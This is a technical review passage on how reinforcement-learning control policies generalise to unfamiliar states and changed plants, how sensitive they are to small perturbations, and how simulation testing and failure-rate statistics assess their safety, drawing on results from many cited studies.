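A policy can encounter an unfamiliar state even when the plant has not changed. Suppose a policy is trained on the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and training covers only states from −1 to 1. Starting at x = 3 then gives the policy a new state, while changing the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.8 gives it a different plant. Training from more varied starting states can help with unfamiliar states, but on a different plant the right action in the same state may be different.

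The early experiments mostly tested policies in new states. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) asked whether the standard simulated robot tasks needed neural networks. They trained linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant, and compared them with published scores for networks on six tasks. The linear policy scored much higher on the swimmer (366 against 131), 14% lower on the cheetah, and at most 8% lower on the other four tasks. A slightly richer policy, which first passed the readings through fixed random sine functions, beat the networks on five of the six. The networks were trained with a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

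These policies worked only near the motions they had practised. The standard tasks start every episode in almost the same pose, and several end the episode when the robot falls. A simulated walker trained this way walked well from an upright start, but it fell after a small disturbance and could not get up.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then started some training episodes with the walker lying on the ground, stopped ending episodes after a fall, and adjusted the reward to match. They tested the policies by pushing the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, which they had never done in training. Policies trained from varied starts handled the pushes best. They did better than policies trained from narrow starts without early endings, so the benefit did not come only from letting episodes continue after a fall.

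On this harder walking task, the linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. The best policy used 500 sine functions, and a neural network came second. Linear policies did well on the original tasks partly because those tasks required them to perform well in only a small region of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too limited to show which kind of policy is best for control.

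In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) measured how many different starts a policy needs to train on. In a simulator, the random seed determines how an episode begins, including the position of the goal in their robot-arm tasks. They trained PPO policies on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested each on 100 others. In a task where an arm throws a ball into a box, the average test return was −101 after training on one seed, −75 with two, −53 with five and −50 with 100, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first five.

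The number of training seeds needed to close the gap between training and test performance depends heavily on the task. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in random places and told the policy which one to hit, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds. With a single seed, test performance rose a little at first and then fell as the policy specialised further. The training return kept improving, so an engineer who looked only at that would have missed the decline.

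Multiplying the arm's initial state by 100, the largest multiplier tested, reduced the return by 9 to 17 points, regardless of the number of training seeds. The difference between one training seed and five was much larger, at about 48 points. For this task, training with several goals therefore mattered more than how far the test starts were from the training starts.

A policy may not encounter a state in training because its actions never led there, or because no policy could have reached that state from the training start. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a deep Q-network on both kinds of state in Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player colours in line segments while avoiding enemies. They produced reachable but unfamiliar states by having a person or another trained network play,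 or by making 10 or 20 random moves, before the network took over. They produced unreachable states by editing the game, for example by removing enemies, moving the player's start or colouring in a few segments beforehand.

The worst failures were in unreachable states. The player mostly stood still when segments were already coloured in or when it started from a new position. In one example, a single coloured segment cut the score about tenfold, although it left the player with less to do. To check whether these two edited versions of the game were simply harder, Witty and colleagues also trained networks on them. Those networks earned 77% and 90% of the original score, so most of the loss came from the policy. The original network also overestimated how much reward it would earn from unfamiliar states, so its value estimates would have been a poor way to detect these failures.

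Beginning each training episode with 50 random moves nearly doubled the network's reward, both when it took over from human players and in all of the edited games. The network read images and chose among five moves, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a controller that reads a few physical quantities. But a controller can face a similar situation if, for example, it always starts a motor from rest in training and then has to restart it while it is still spinning after a brief power cut.

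Whether a state looks new to a network also depends on how the designer represents it. Mesbah and Wu (2026) show this in *Before We Adapt* with world models, networks that predict the next state from the current state and action so that a policy can plan ahead. They trained two kinds of world model in one room of a grid and tested them in three other rooms without further training. The agent turned and moved by the same rules in every room.

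Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the inputs included the agent's global coordinates, but stayed much more stable when the inputs were its direction and its distances to the nearest obstacles. A model that received both kinds of input had errors between the two. Even moving the original room 26 or 39 cells sideways, with its layout unchanged, increased the errors of the coordinate-based models. Each room covers only a twelfth of the coordinate scale, so the move put the coordinates well outside the range seen in training.

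Mesbah and Wu measured one-step prediction error, not reward, so their results do not show how much worse an agent would plan. They do suggest giving a drone policy its distance from the target instead of its absolute position, so that its inputs stay familiar anywhere on a flat site. Learning to predict the plant does not guarantee better generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues added outputs for the next state and reward to their PPO networks, the generalisation gap grew in the throwing task and appeared in a reaching task that had previously shown none.

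All these tests measure how well a policy did, but not where a bad run began to go wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) tries to locate that point by training a second network to track progress. The network learns from demonstrations of four or five related tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle from starting points that shift gradually. Its output should be non-negative in safe states, negative in unsafe ones, and lower at each step until the car reaches the goal. The output should also fall from one task in the series to the next.

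They then ran ten learning algorithms on 6 or 15 further tasks from each series and counted the states in which this progress measure violated one of its conditions. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. With obstacles present, most algorithms generalised poorly, and violations exceeded 90% in some runs.

Part of this agreement follows from the scoring, since every step after a collision counts as a violation and a collision also means a failed task. The method still requires running each policy on new tasks, so its main advantage over counting successes is that it identifies particular steps. Subramanian and colleagues call the progress measure a certificate, but its guarantee covers only the demonstrations, not a policy's behaviour on an unseen task, and it holds only if the trained network meets the conditions on those demonstrations.

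### Training on many versions of the plant

The most common way to prepare a policy for a changed plant is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass and friction at the start of each training episode. Training produces a single policy that does well on average across these values. Its weights stay fixed in operation, and it needs no input identifying which version of the plant it is controlling.

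For the plant x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), the rule u = −Kx multiplies the deviation x by a − K at each step. If training draws a uniformly from 0.5 to 1.9 and penalises squared deviations, the best single gain is K = 1.2. The deviation then shrinks to at most 70% of its previous size at each step for every a in the range. A gain matched to the actual plant would remove the deviation in one step, so the policy loses some performance by using one gain for the whole range.

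There is also a limit to the range of conditions a policy can cover, however much it is trained. At a = 2.5, this rule multiplies the deviation by 1.3 at each step, so the loop is unstable. Widening the training range would change the gain K, but no fixed gain can stabilise two plants whose coefficients differ by 2 or more. A neural policy is more flexible than a single gain, but without memory it must still choose the same action for every plant in the same state.

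In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of training under varied conditions on four simulated tasks. In each task they scaled two physical quantities, such as mass, friction or gravity, to between 0.1 and 3 times their default values. They trained one PPO policy on only the default plant and another on 26 versions, then tested both on 100 further versions from the same range. Training on many versions raised the average return by 27% for a four-legged robot and by 72% for an inverted pendulum, and roughly doubled it for a hopper and a running cheetah. Results varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of more than a third of the mean for the cheetah.

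These 100 test plants lie inside the training range of one policy and mostly outside that of the other, which was trained only on the defaults. The result therefore shows that training across the range helps, but not that randomisation helps beyond it.

Usaratniwart and colleagues were mainly interested in an alternative for cases where a developer can obtain only a final score from the other plants, perhaps because the plants' owners will not share detailed data. Their method trains policies only on the default plant and alters the reward until the resulting policy scores well on 25 other versions. The method beat domain randomisation on two tasks and lost to it on two. A full search runs 6,000 short training sessions, or about 490 million simulation steps, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. The search also keeps the best-scoring policy at every stage, and the researchers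 acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of altering the reward from the effect of picking the best of many policies.

They also tested the policies on a grid of settings up to 4.5 times the defaults. On most tasks, their method still did well when one quantity exceeded 3 times its default, but its returns dropped significantly when both did. Varying one quantity at a time would have overstated how well the method generalises. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as quantities are added, since 15 values each make 225 combinations for two quantities and more than 11 million for six.

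Fixed policies can also tolerate some equipment faults. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), Dally and van Kampen tested a SAC controller on a simulated jet. It completed a climbing turn in six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at −15 degrees and ailerons that had lost 70% of their effectiveness. The results support claims about only those six cases, so a rudder jammed at a larger angle, or two of the faults together, would be a new context.

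### Policies that infer the plant from recent motion

A policy with memory can estimate the coefficient a in the same way as it inferred the direction of the motor's wiring. Suppose that a has risen to 2.5, x is 1, and the policy begins with its usual action of −0.7. The next reading is 1.8. From the two readings and the action, the policy can work out that

a = (1.8 + 0.7) / 1 = 2.5

and the action −2.5 × 1.8 = −4.5 then brings x to zero. A recurrent network can learn to make this kind of inference without being given the formula. It carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new reading. Its weights stay frozen, and only the contents of the memory change.

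Benad and colleagues designed a policy with memory, in which an encoder network summarises a sample of recent steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the change that followed. For most tasks, it condenses about 25 of the last 128 steps into eight numbers. The encoder is trained to produce a summary that helps another network predict the next change in state, so the summary reflects how the plant moves and not which actions earned reward. A hypernetwork then turns the eight numbers into weights for a small part of the policy. The plant's recent behaviour can therefore alter the control rule itself, for example by reversing its response when a motor runs backwards.

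Keeping the reward out of this process was essential. When Benad and colleagues let the policy's training signal adjust the hypernetwork as well, returns fell to near zero.

On the tasks with reversed or swapped actions, the policy with memory scored 0.73 outside the training range, while the fixed policy scored 0.37. A third policy, which received the true context as an extra input, scored 0.64. Benad and colleagues suggest that this third policy became too dependent on the exact masses and lengths it had seen in training, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. When only physical quantities varied, memory helped much less, raising the score from 0.55 to 0.59. In one walking task, domain randomisation alone was sufficient.

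In nearly all of the tasks used to measure the large advantage on reversed actions, only the mass or length went outside the training range, and both the normal and the altered actuator settings appeared in training. The policy therefore had to recognise a fault it had already practised with, on a somewhat different body. The experiment does not test a fault absent from training, such as an arm with one of its two motors reversed and the other normal.

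Policies with memory have also worked on real aircraft. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno trained a single policy to fly many different quadrotors. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate policy for each by reinforcement learning, and then trained one recurrent network to imitate all 1,000 policies. The final network has only 2,084 parameters. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms and had different motors, frames and propellers. The researchers also tested it in wind, under pushes and with changed propellers.

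Testing the policy on ten real aircraft gives stronger evidence than a simulated test, because real aircraft differ from the simulator in ways that nobody programmed. The aircraft span a 75-fold range of mass, which a simple controller with a single fixed gain could not be expected to handle. Ten aircraft are still too few to estimate how often the policy would fail, and all ten belong to a family of machines that the training was designed to cover.

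Inference from motion has two weaknesses, both illustrated by the one-number plant. First, the policy has to act before it has any evidence, and in the example the deviation grows from 1 to 1.8 in that time. If the safe limit were 1.5, the correct second action would come too late. Second, the estimate of a is more sensitive to measurement error when the plant is almost still. An error of 0.01 in the second reading changes the estimate by 0.01 when x is 1, but by 0.5 when x is 0.02. A controller that has held its target steadily for an hour may therefore have a poor estimate of how the plant would respond to a large disturbance. Memory also makes formal proof harder, because the proof has to cover both the contents of the memory and the state of the plant.

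### Updating the weights in operation

A policy can also continue to learn while it controls the machine. In the running example, an update rule could change the gain after each step:

K ← K + 0.5 · x(k+1)/x(k)

The ratio x(k+1)/x(k) equals a − K, so each update closes half the distance between the gain and its ideal value. If a is 2.5 and K starts at 0.7, the deviation goes from 1 to 1.8, 1.62, 0.73 and 0.16. This is slower than the ideal memory policy, but the rule does not depend on any training range and would also work if a were 5 or 10, provided the plant could withstand the first few steps. A memory network is not guaranteed to work on an unusual plant, because its response is learned from a limited set of examples.

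If the factor in the update rule were 2.5 instead of 0.5, each update would overshoot and make the error in the gain 1.5 times as large, so the learning would destabilise a plant that a fixed gain might have controlled. Classical adaptive control has stability proofs for controllers with a simple known structure, but no comparable general proof covers a deep network whose thousands of weights all change at once.

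Designers therefore tend to limit which parts can change. *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024) combines a SAC policy trained in advance with additional layers that learn during flight. These layers are adjusted using a simple local model of the aircraft, estimated from recent measurements. They initially leave the policy's behaviour unchanged, so the aircraft does not start the flight with random actions. In simulations of a Cessna Citation II, the combination tracked commands slightly better than the SAC policy alone, and the improvement was largest after a fault that affected pitch control.

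Another option is to freeze the whole network and adapt a conventional controller underneath it, as Vernade and colleagues did for their two-legged robot. The adaptive part then has a structure that engineers understand.

Continued learning also complicates standard experiments, which rely on the policy staying the same after the test. After an hour of updates, the controller has weights that no earlier test covered, and they depend on what happened during that hour. Two controllers that were identical in the morning could respond differently to the same fault by evening. An experimenter therefore has to vary the sequence of conditions as well as the conditions themselves, for example by letting the controller adapt to a heavy load and then suddenly removing the load.

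## Experiments on sensitivity to small changes

A policy can also be sensitive to changes too small for an engineer to notice. Sensor measurements of the state are never exact, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different networks. If such small differences substantially alter the machine's behaviour, engineers cannot predict what it will do, even on a familiar plant.

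### How fast two runs separate

Suppose the same policy controls two copies of a plant, which start from slightly different states s₀ and ŝ₀. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which the gap between them grows or shrinks:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

After t steps, a small gap is multiplied by roughly e^(λt). In the running example, the rule u = −0.7x halves the gap at every step, so λ = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Without control, the gap grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so λ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18.

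The state can stay bounded even when an exponent is positive. A plant with several state variables has one exponent for each, and their sum is the growth rate of a small volume of states. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the volume shrinks while stretching in at least one direction. Nearby runs then separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, and the loop is chaotic.

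Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks were steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up. The other four were making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the plant and trains its policy on trajectories the model predicts, with three seeds per task. They also included a controller that took no action. They shifted each of 20 starting states by 10⁻⁴ along each dimension and tracked the gaps between the original and shifted trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling the gaps every ten steps to keep them small.

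With no action, the exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simple tasks, so small differences died away. Dreamer V3 made the same three tasks mildly chaotic, and all three algorithms made the walker and cheetah tasks chaotic.

Dreamer V3's exponent for the walking task was 0.16. At that rate, a gap of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in about 57 steps, and a sensor ten times as accurate would add only 14 steps. The reciprocal of the exponent, here about six steps, is the Lyapunov time. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are no longer meaningful.

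### Steady scores on unpredictable paths

Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative in the three simple tasks, even under Dreamer V3, so the reward was stable although the motion was not. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward was chaotic too. When they tilted the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees under a SAC policy, the run diverged from the original after about 50 steps and the total reward changed significantly. The policy performed well on average, but some tiny shifts greatly reduced the total reward.

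A small change to the running example shows how a score can be steady when the path is not. Suppose a network with two ReLU units computes

π(x) = 0.1 − 3.2 max(0, x) − 0.8 max(0, −x)

With the feedback u(k) = 0.1 − 1.2x(k) − 2|x(k)|, the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) becomes x(k+1) = 0.1 − 2|x(k)|. Any run that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 stays in that range, but a small gap between two runs doubles at each step. Runs that start at 0.0370 and 0.0371 are at 0.012 and −0.090 after ten steps. If the reward is −x², its long-run average is −0.0033 per step from almost any start in the range. The reward depends only on the distance from the target, so many different paths have the same average reward.

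Dreamer V3 balanced the pole in much the same way, scoring 979 out of a possible 1,000 while the cart and pole kept moving around within a region of high reward. This movement may be harmless for a pole on a cart, but not for a robot arm working near people who need to know where it will be.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault had Dreamer V3's model predict three futures from the same state and penalised the policy for the variance between them.

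| Task | Return before | Return after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Pole balancing | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Pole swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, running | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

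The largest loss of return was 8%, for the cheetah. The exponent fell in six tasks, but only the point mass became stable, and the pole swing-up became more chaotic. In the walking task, a gap of 10⁻⁴ still grew to 1 in 66 steps, compared with 57 without the penalty. The penalty helped more against random sensor noise, improving performance in four of the six tasks tested and leaving it about the same in the other two.

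Young and Pugeault (*GIFT*, 2026) trace the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy isn't rewarded for returning an arm, for example, to its usual path. Their newer method picks the highest-scoring of 128 runs and trains the policy further to follow it in every observed dimension. SAC's exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56 across six walker and humanoid tasks. The walker's return on the running task fell by 3%, while the humanoid's returns rose.

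The results for PPO were weaker. Its exponent rose in the walking task, where the return fell by 6%, and in the other tasks the exponent fell by a factor of about three at most. PPO had failed to learn the humanoid tasks, with returns below 84 out of 1,000, yet its exponents in them were only about 0.01. A policy that fails the same way every time can have a low exponent, so the exponent is informative only alongside the return.

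### Worst-case errors in sensor readings

A noisy or faulty sensor alters the policy's input at every step, while the plant responds from its true state. If the rule u = −0.7x receives x + e instead of x, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k)

Independent random errors between −ε and ε partly cancel, and x typically stays about 0.47ε from the target. If the error stays at ε, x settles at −1.4ε, about three times as far away. Tests with random noise therefore understate the harm that errors of the same size can do.

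Researchers search for harmful input errors by running an optimiser or training a second policy to lower the original policy's return. They call this an attack, although a fault could produce the same errors by chance. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) compares plain PPO with three versions trained to resist such errors. SA-PPO penalises differences between the policy's actions for true and altered readings. ATLA-PPO trains the policy against a learned attacker, and WocaR-PPO favours actions whose estimated worst-case return is high. The table gives discounted returns on a cheetah task, with errors of up to 0.2 in each input.

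| Training | No error | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 322 | 22 |
| SA-PPO | 349 | 349 | 338 |
| ATLA-PPO | 346 | 328 | 87 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331 | 324 | 287 |

Random errors reduced plain PPO's return by about a quarter, and the worst errors reduced it by 95%. Without errors, the three robust versions had returns 17% to 21% lower than plain PPO's. Plain PPO also scored higher than all three under random errors of up to 0.15, so on this task robust training helped only when errors were larger or more harmful.

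A single error limit for all sensors also hides large differences in how much each sensor's errors affect a policy. When Chen and colleagues added a constant 0.4 to a hopping robot's torso-angle reading, the return of its PPO policy did not fall. The same error in the torso's angular velocity cut the return from 3,548 to 415.

The strength of a learned attacker depends on its training settings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that worked best against one policy were often ineffective against another. A policy can therefore look robust because the tester chose the wrong settings for the attackers. Andam et al. used 2,328 attackers per policy, whereas earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. They also found that averages were misleading, since among five policies that each faced 432 attackers,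 the one with the best mean and median return also had catastrophic failures.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report that WocaR's return on the cheetah task fell from 5,666 to −89 with errors of up to 0.15. Chen and colleagues had found a loss of only 9% with errors of that size. The two results are not directly comparable, because Andam and colleagues left out the SA penalty that earlier work combined with WocaR. When they restored it, the worst return was 4,397.

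The same paper shows that how much error-free return is lost to robustness depends on the task. On the hopper, the policy with the best worst-case return scored 2,617 without errors and 1,487 under attack, while the policy with the best error-free return scored 3,555 and 1,129. On the cheetah, adjusting the SA penalty's weight during training raised the worst-case return from 3,796 to 4,802 without reducing error-free return. Robust training also takes longer. In the first paper's timings, plain PPO took 1.2 hours and most of the robust methods took between 1.7 and 4.6 hours.

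Attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. Testing one method on one task against all 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 processor-hours but covered only three kinds of attack.

### Rapid switching and smoother policies

A policy that responds strongly to small changes in its input can also switch rapidly back and forth between actions. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) notes that in building climate control, this switching accelerates wear on valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. To reduce it, the paper subtracts from the reward a multiple of Σ|a_t − a_(t−1)|, the total change in the actions since the last step.

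Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a similar penalty in the actor's training loss and increase its weight gradually:

L = L_RL + (k/K) λ ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

L_RL is the usual loss, μ(s) and μ(s′) are the actions at successive states, k is the current training step, K is the total number of steps, and λ is now the penalty's final weight. The policy can first learn what earns reward and then learn to do it smoothly. Across five tasks, each with PPO and SAC, the penalty reduced a measure of high-frequency action by 63% on average, and the mean return was no lower in any of the ten cases. The researchers chose the penalty's settings partly to preserve return, so results may be worse without that tuning. Training with the penalty took about 20% longer.

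They also tested LipsNet++, which penalises the network's slope during training to keep its Lipschitz constant small. This limits the policy's response to every change in its input, including those that require a strong one. In the running example, u = −Kx stabilises the plant only if K is between 0.2 and 2.2, so no policy with a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 can bring the deviation to zero. With PPO, LipsNet++ lowered the return by 29% on the hopper, 33% on the walker and 39% on a lunar lander, but raised it by 63% on a four-legged robot. With SAC, it lowered the return by at most 6%.

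Training for smoothness can also make a policy less precise. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, removing the smoothness terms from training made the robot track reference motions more accurately, but its actions changed 2.7 times as much from step to step. It is also not always clear why a smoothness penalty works. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some earlier successes came indirectly, from smoothing the value function.

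Jitter also reduced accuracy on a real robot arm. Ahn and colleagues trained a PPO policy that held the arm within 5 cm of a target for one second in 88.5% of simulated trials. On the real arm it did so for one of 36 targets, because the arm oscillated more than in simulation. With their penalty, the policy reached six targets to within 5 cm and 26 to within 10 cm, while plain PPO reached three to within 10 cm. They trained without domain randomisation, which may account for part of the drop from simulation to the real arm. In a second task, placing a cube, plain PPO succeeded in four of ten trials and the smoother policy in five, which is too few trials to show which is better.

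Smoother policies also tolerated random sensor noise better. At the highest noise level tested on the hopper, SAC's return was 1,846 with the penalty and 1,114 without it. Because the noise was random, these tests do not show how the smoother policies would respond to worst-case errors.

### Policies from different random seeds

The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the random choices made in training. *GzDRL* (2026) isolated its effect on a hovering task in a deterministic simulator. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds varied widely. Results were harder to repeat in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), where paired reruns differed by up to 47% in return. In four of the five pairs, the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training.

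This variation makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable when they are based on only a few runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis of video-game results in which a change that did nothing appeared to help in about half of the comparisons that used five runs per task. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that two thirds did not adequately address variation between training runs.

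An average over seeds describes the training method rather than the one network an operator installs. Policies trained with different seeds can also learn different strategies. In a peg-insertion task in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot, where it needed precise timing. The researchers therefore trained several policies and chose the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. They found that the success rate with added noise correlated well with real-world performance.

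*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained 100 policy networks to imitate the same expert and found some that behaved identically in tests but gave different weight to their inputs. Two policies with identical test results may therefore still respond differently to an unfamiliar input.

Tests on hardware usually cover only a few seeds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three training methods, with three seeds each, on a real humanoid carrying extra weight on soft ground. Policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed for every seed, and policies from a second method behaved erratically. Policies from the proposed method tracked the commanded speed for all three seeds, but three are too few to rule out an occasional bad seed.

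## Simulation testing and estimates of failure rates

A simulator lets engineers run a policy thousands of times without risking the machine. They use these runs to find failures and to estimate how often failures occur, but the two uses need different samples. Engineers searching for failures concentrate on bad conditions, so the share of those runs that fail does not show how often the policy would fail in ordinary operation. To estimate that rate, they need to sample runs at random from the conditions in which the policy will be used, and if failures are rare, almost all of those runs will end without one.

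### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for one run that breaks a stated requirement. The tester first defines a number for each run, called the robustness, which is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when it does not. If a car must stay at least d metres behind the car in front, the robustness is the smallest value of (gap − d) during the run. An optimiser simulates a few random inputs, such as speed profiles for the car in front, and computes the robustness of each run. It then selects new inputs that are likely to lower the robustness, and repeats the process until it finds a run with negative robustness or the computing budget runs out.

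Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, tried four such optimisers on learned and conventional controllers for industrial systems. They ran each search 30 times, with up to 300 simulations per run. The table shows how many of the 30 runs found a violation.

| Optimiser | Cruise control, TD3 | Engine fuel control, PPO | Engine fuel control, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
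| Global Nelder–Mead | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| CMA-ES | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| SOAR | 0 | 0 | 11 |

A tester using only the last two optimisers would have run 18,000 simulations on the cruise controller without finding a failure, although Nelder–Mead needed about 108 simulations per successful search. The first two optimisers ran in one software tool and the last two in another, which may explain part of the difference, but in either case a search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety.

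Searches work best when robustness falls gradually on the way to a failure. The earlier example policy follows u = −0.7x except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs 0. With a safe range of −1 to 1, the robustness of a run is 1 minus the largest deviation. It falls smoothly as the starting point moves away from 0, and drops below zero only inside the faulty range. Robustness elsewhere doesn't indicate where that range is, so an optimiser can easily step over it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) keeps the same objective but uses language models to propose the inputs.

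### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure, because a violation that requires a very improbable sequence of gusts may not matter in practice. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely near-collisions. It also extends the method to find failures that occur in one system but not in another, which helps when checking a new version against an old one.

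Adaptive stress testing trains a second reinforcement learning agent to control the environment. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), this agent chooses a disturbance at each step, and the simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of that likelihood. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. If the disturbances are independent, their log-likelihoods add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

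*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies adaptive stress testing to a network that steers a simulated aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The network was trained on labelled images, not by reinforcement learning, but the test works the same way for any controller. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never more than 1.02 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds.

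The researchers then let the stress test alter each pixel's brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to a set limit. At each step, a verification tool computed which alteration within that limit would change the steering most. With a limit of 0.027 the search found no failure, but with 0.028 it pushed the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline in 26 steps. When the test instead used the worst of 5,000 random alterations at every step, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, even with a limit of 0.035.

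The failing runs also showed that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed at a gap. A developer can use this finding, for example by adding more images of these crossings to the training data.

The search did not always find the most likely failure. When it could choose among six disturbance settings, including the original two, it returned a less likely failure than it had with those two alone. The likelihoods are also not failure rates, because they depended only on the size of each alteration, and a random alteration of that size would almost never have the harmful pattern.

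### Counting clean runs

To estimate a failure rate, suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent random draws from the conditions of use. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, n must be large enough that a policy with rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

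Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs roughly 3/p runs without a failure. For p = 0.001, the exact formula gives 2,995. The faulty policy above fails from one start in 200, so it would pass this test about three times in ten million. If its faulty range were 50 times narrower, it would pass 74% of the time.

A tester who sees a failure can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, but needs more runs. According to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), after k failures in N runs the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001. If the developer repairs the policy after the failure, the count of runs restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a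 different policy.

For failures per hour, the same reasoning gives 3/λ hours without failure, where λ is the hourly failure rate. Airworthiness guidance for large passenger aircraft sets a target of about one occurrence per 10⁹ flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. This target is based on historical records of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing roughly a tenth of these accidents. The guidance therefore allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together and divided it among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

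Demonstrating this target by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could finish in about 125 days, but their errors would have to be too small to affect an estimate of one failure in a billion hours. Aircraft manufacturers instead combine the failure rates of components. Two independent channels that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Installing two copies of one policy does not give this benefit, because both copies fail in the same states.

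### Sampling rare conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let f(x) be the true probability density of condition x, and q(x) the density from which the tester samples. Each failing run then counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimated failure rate is the average over all n runs:

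p ≈ (1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

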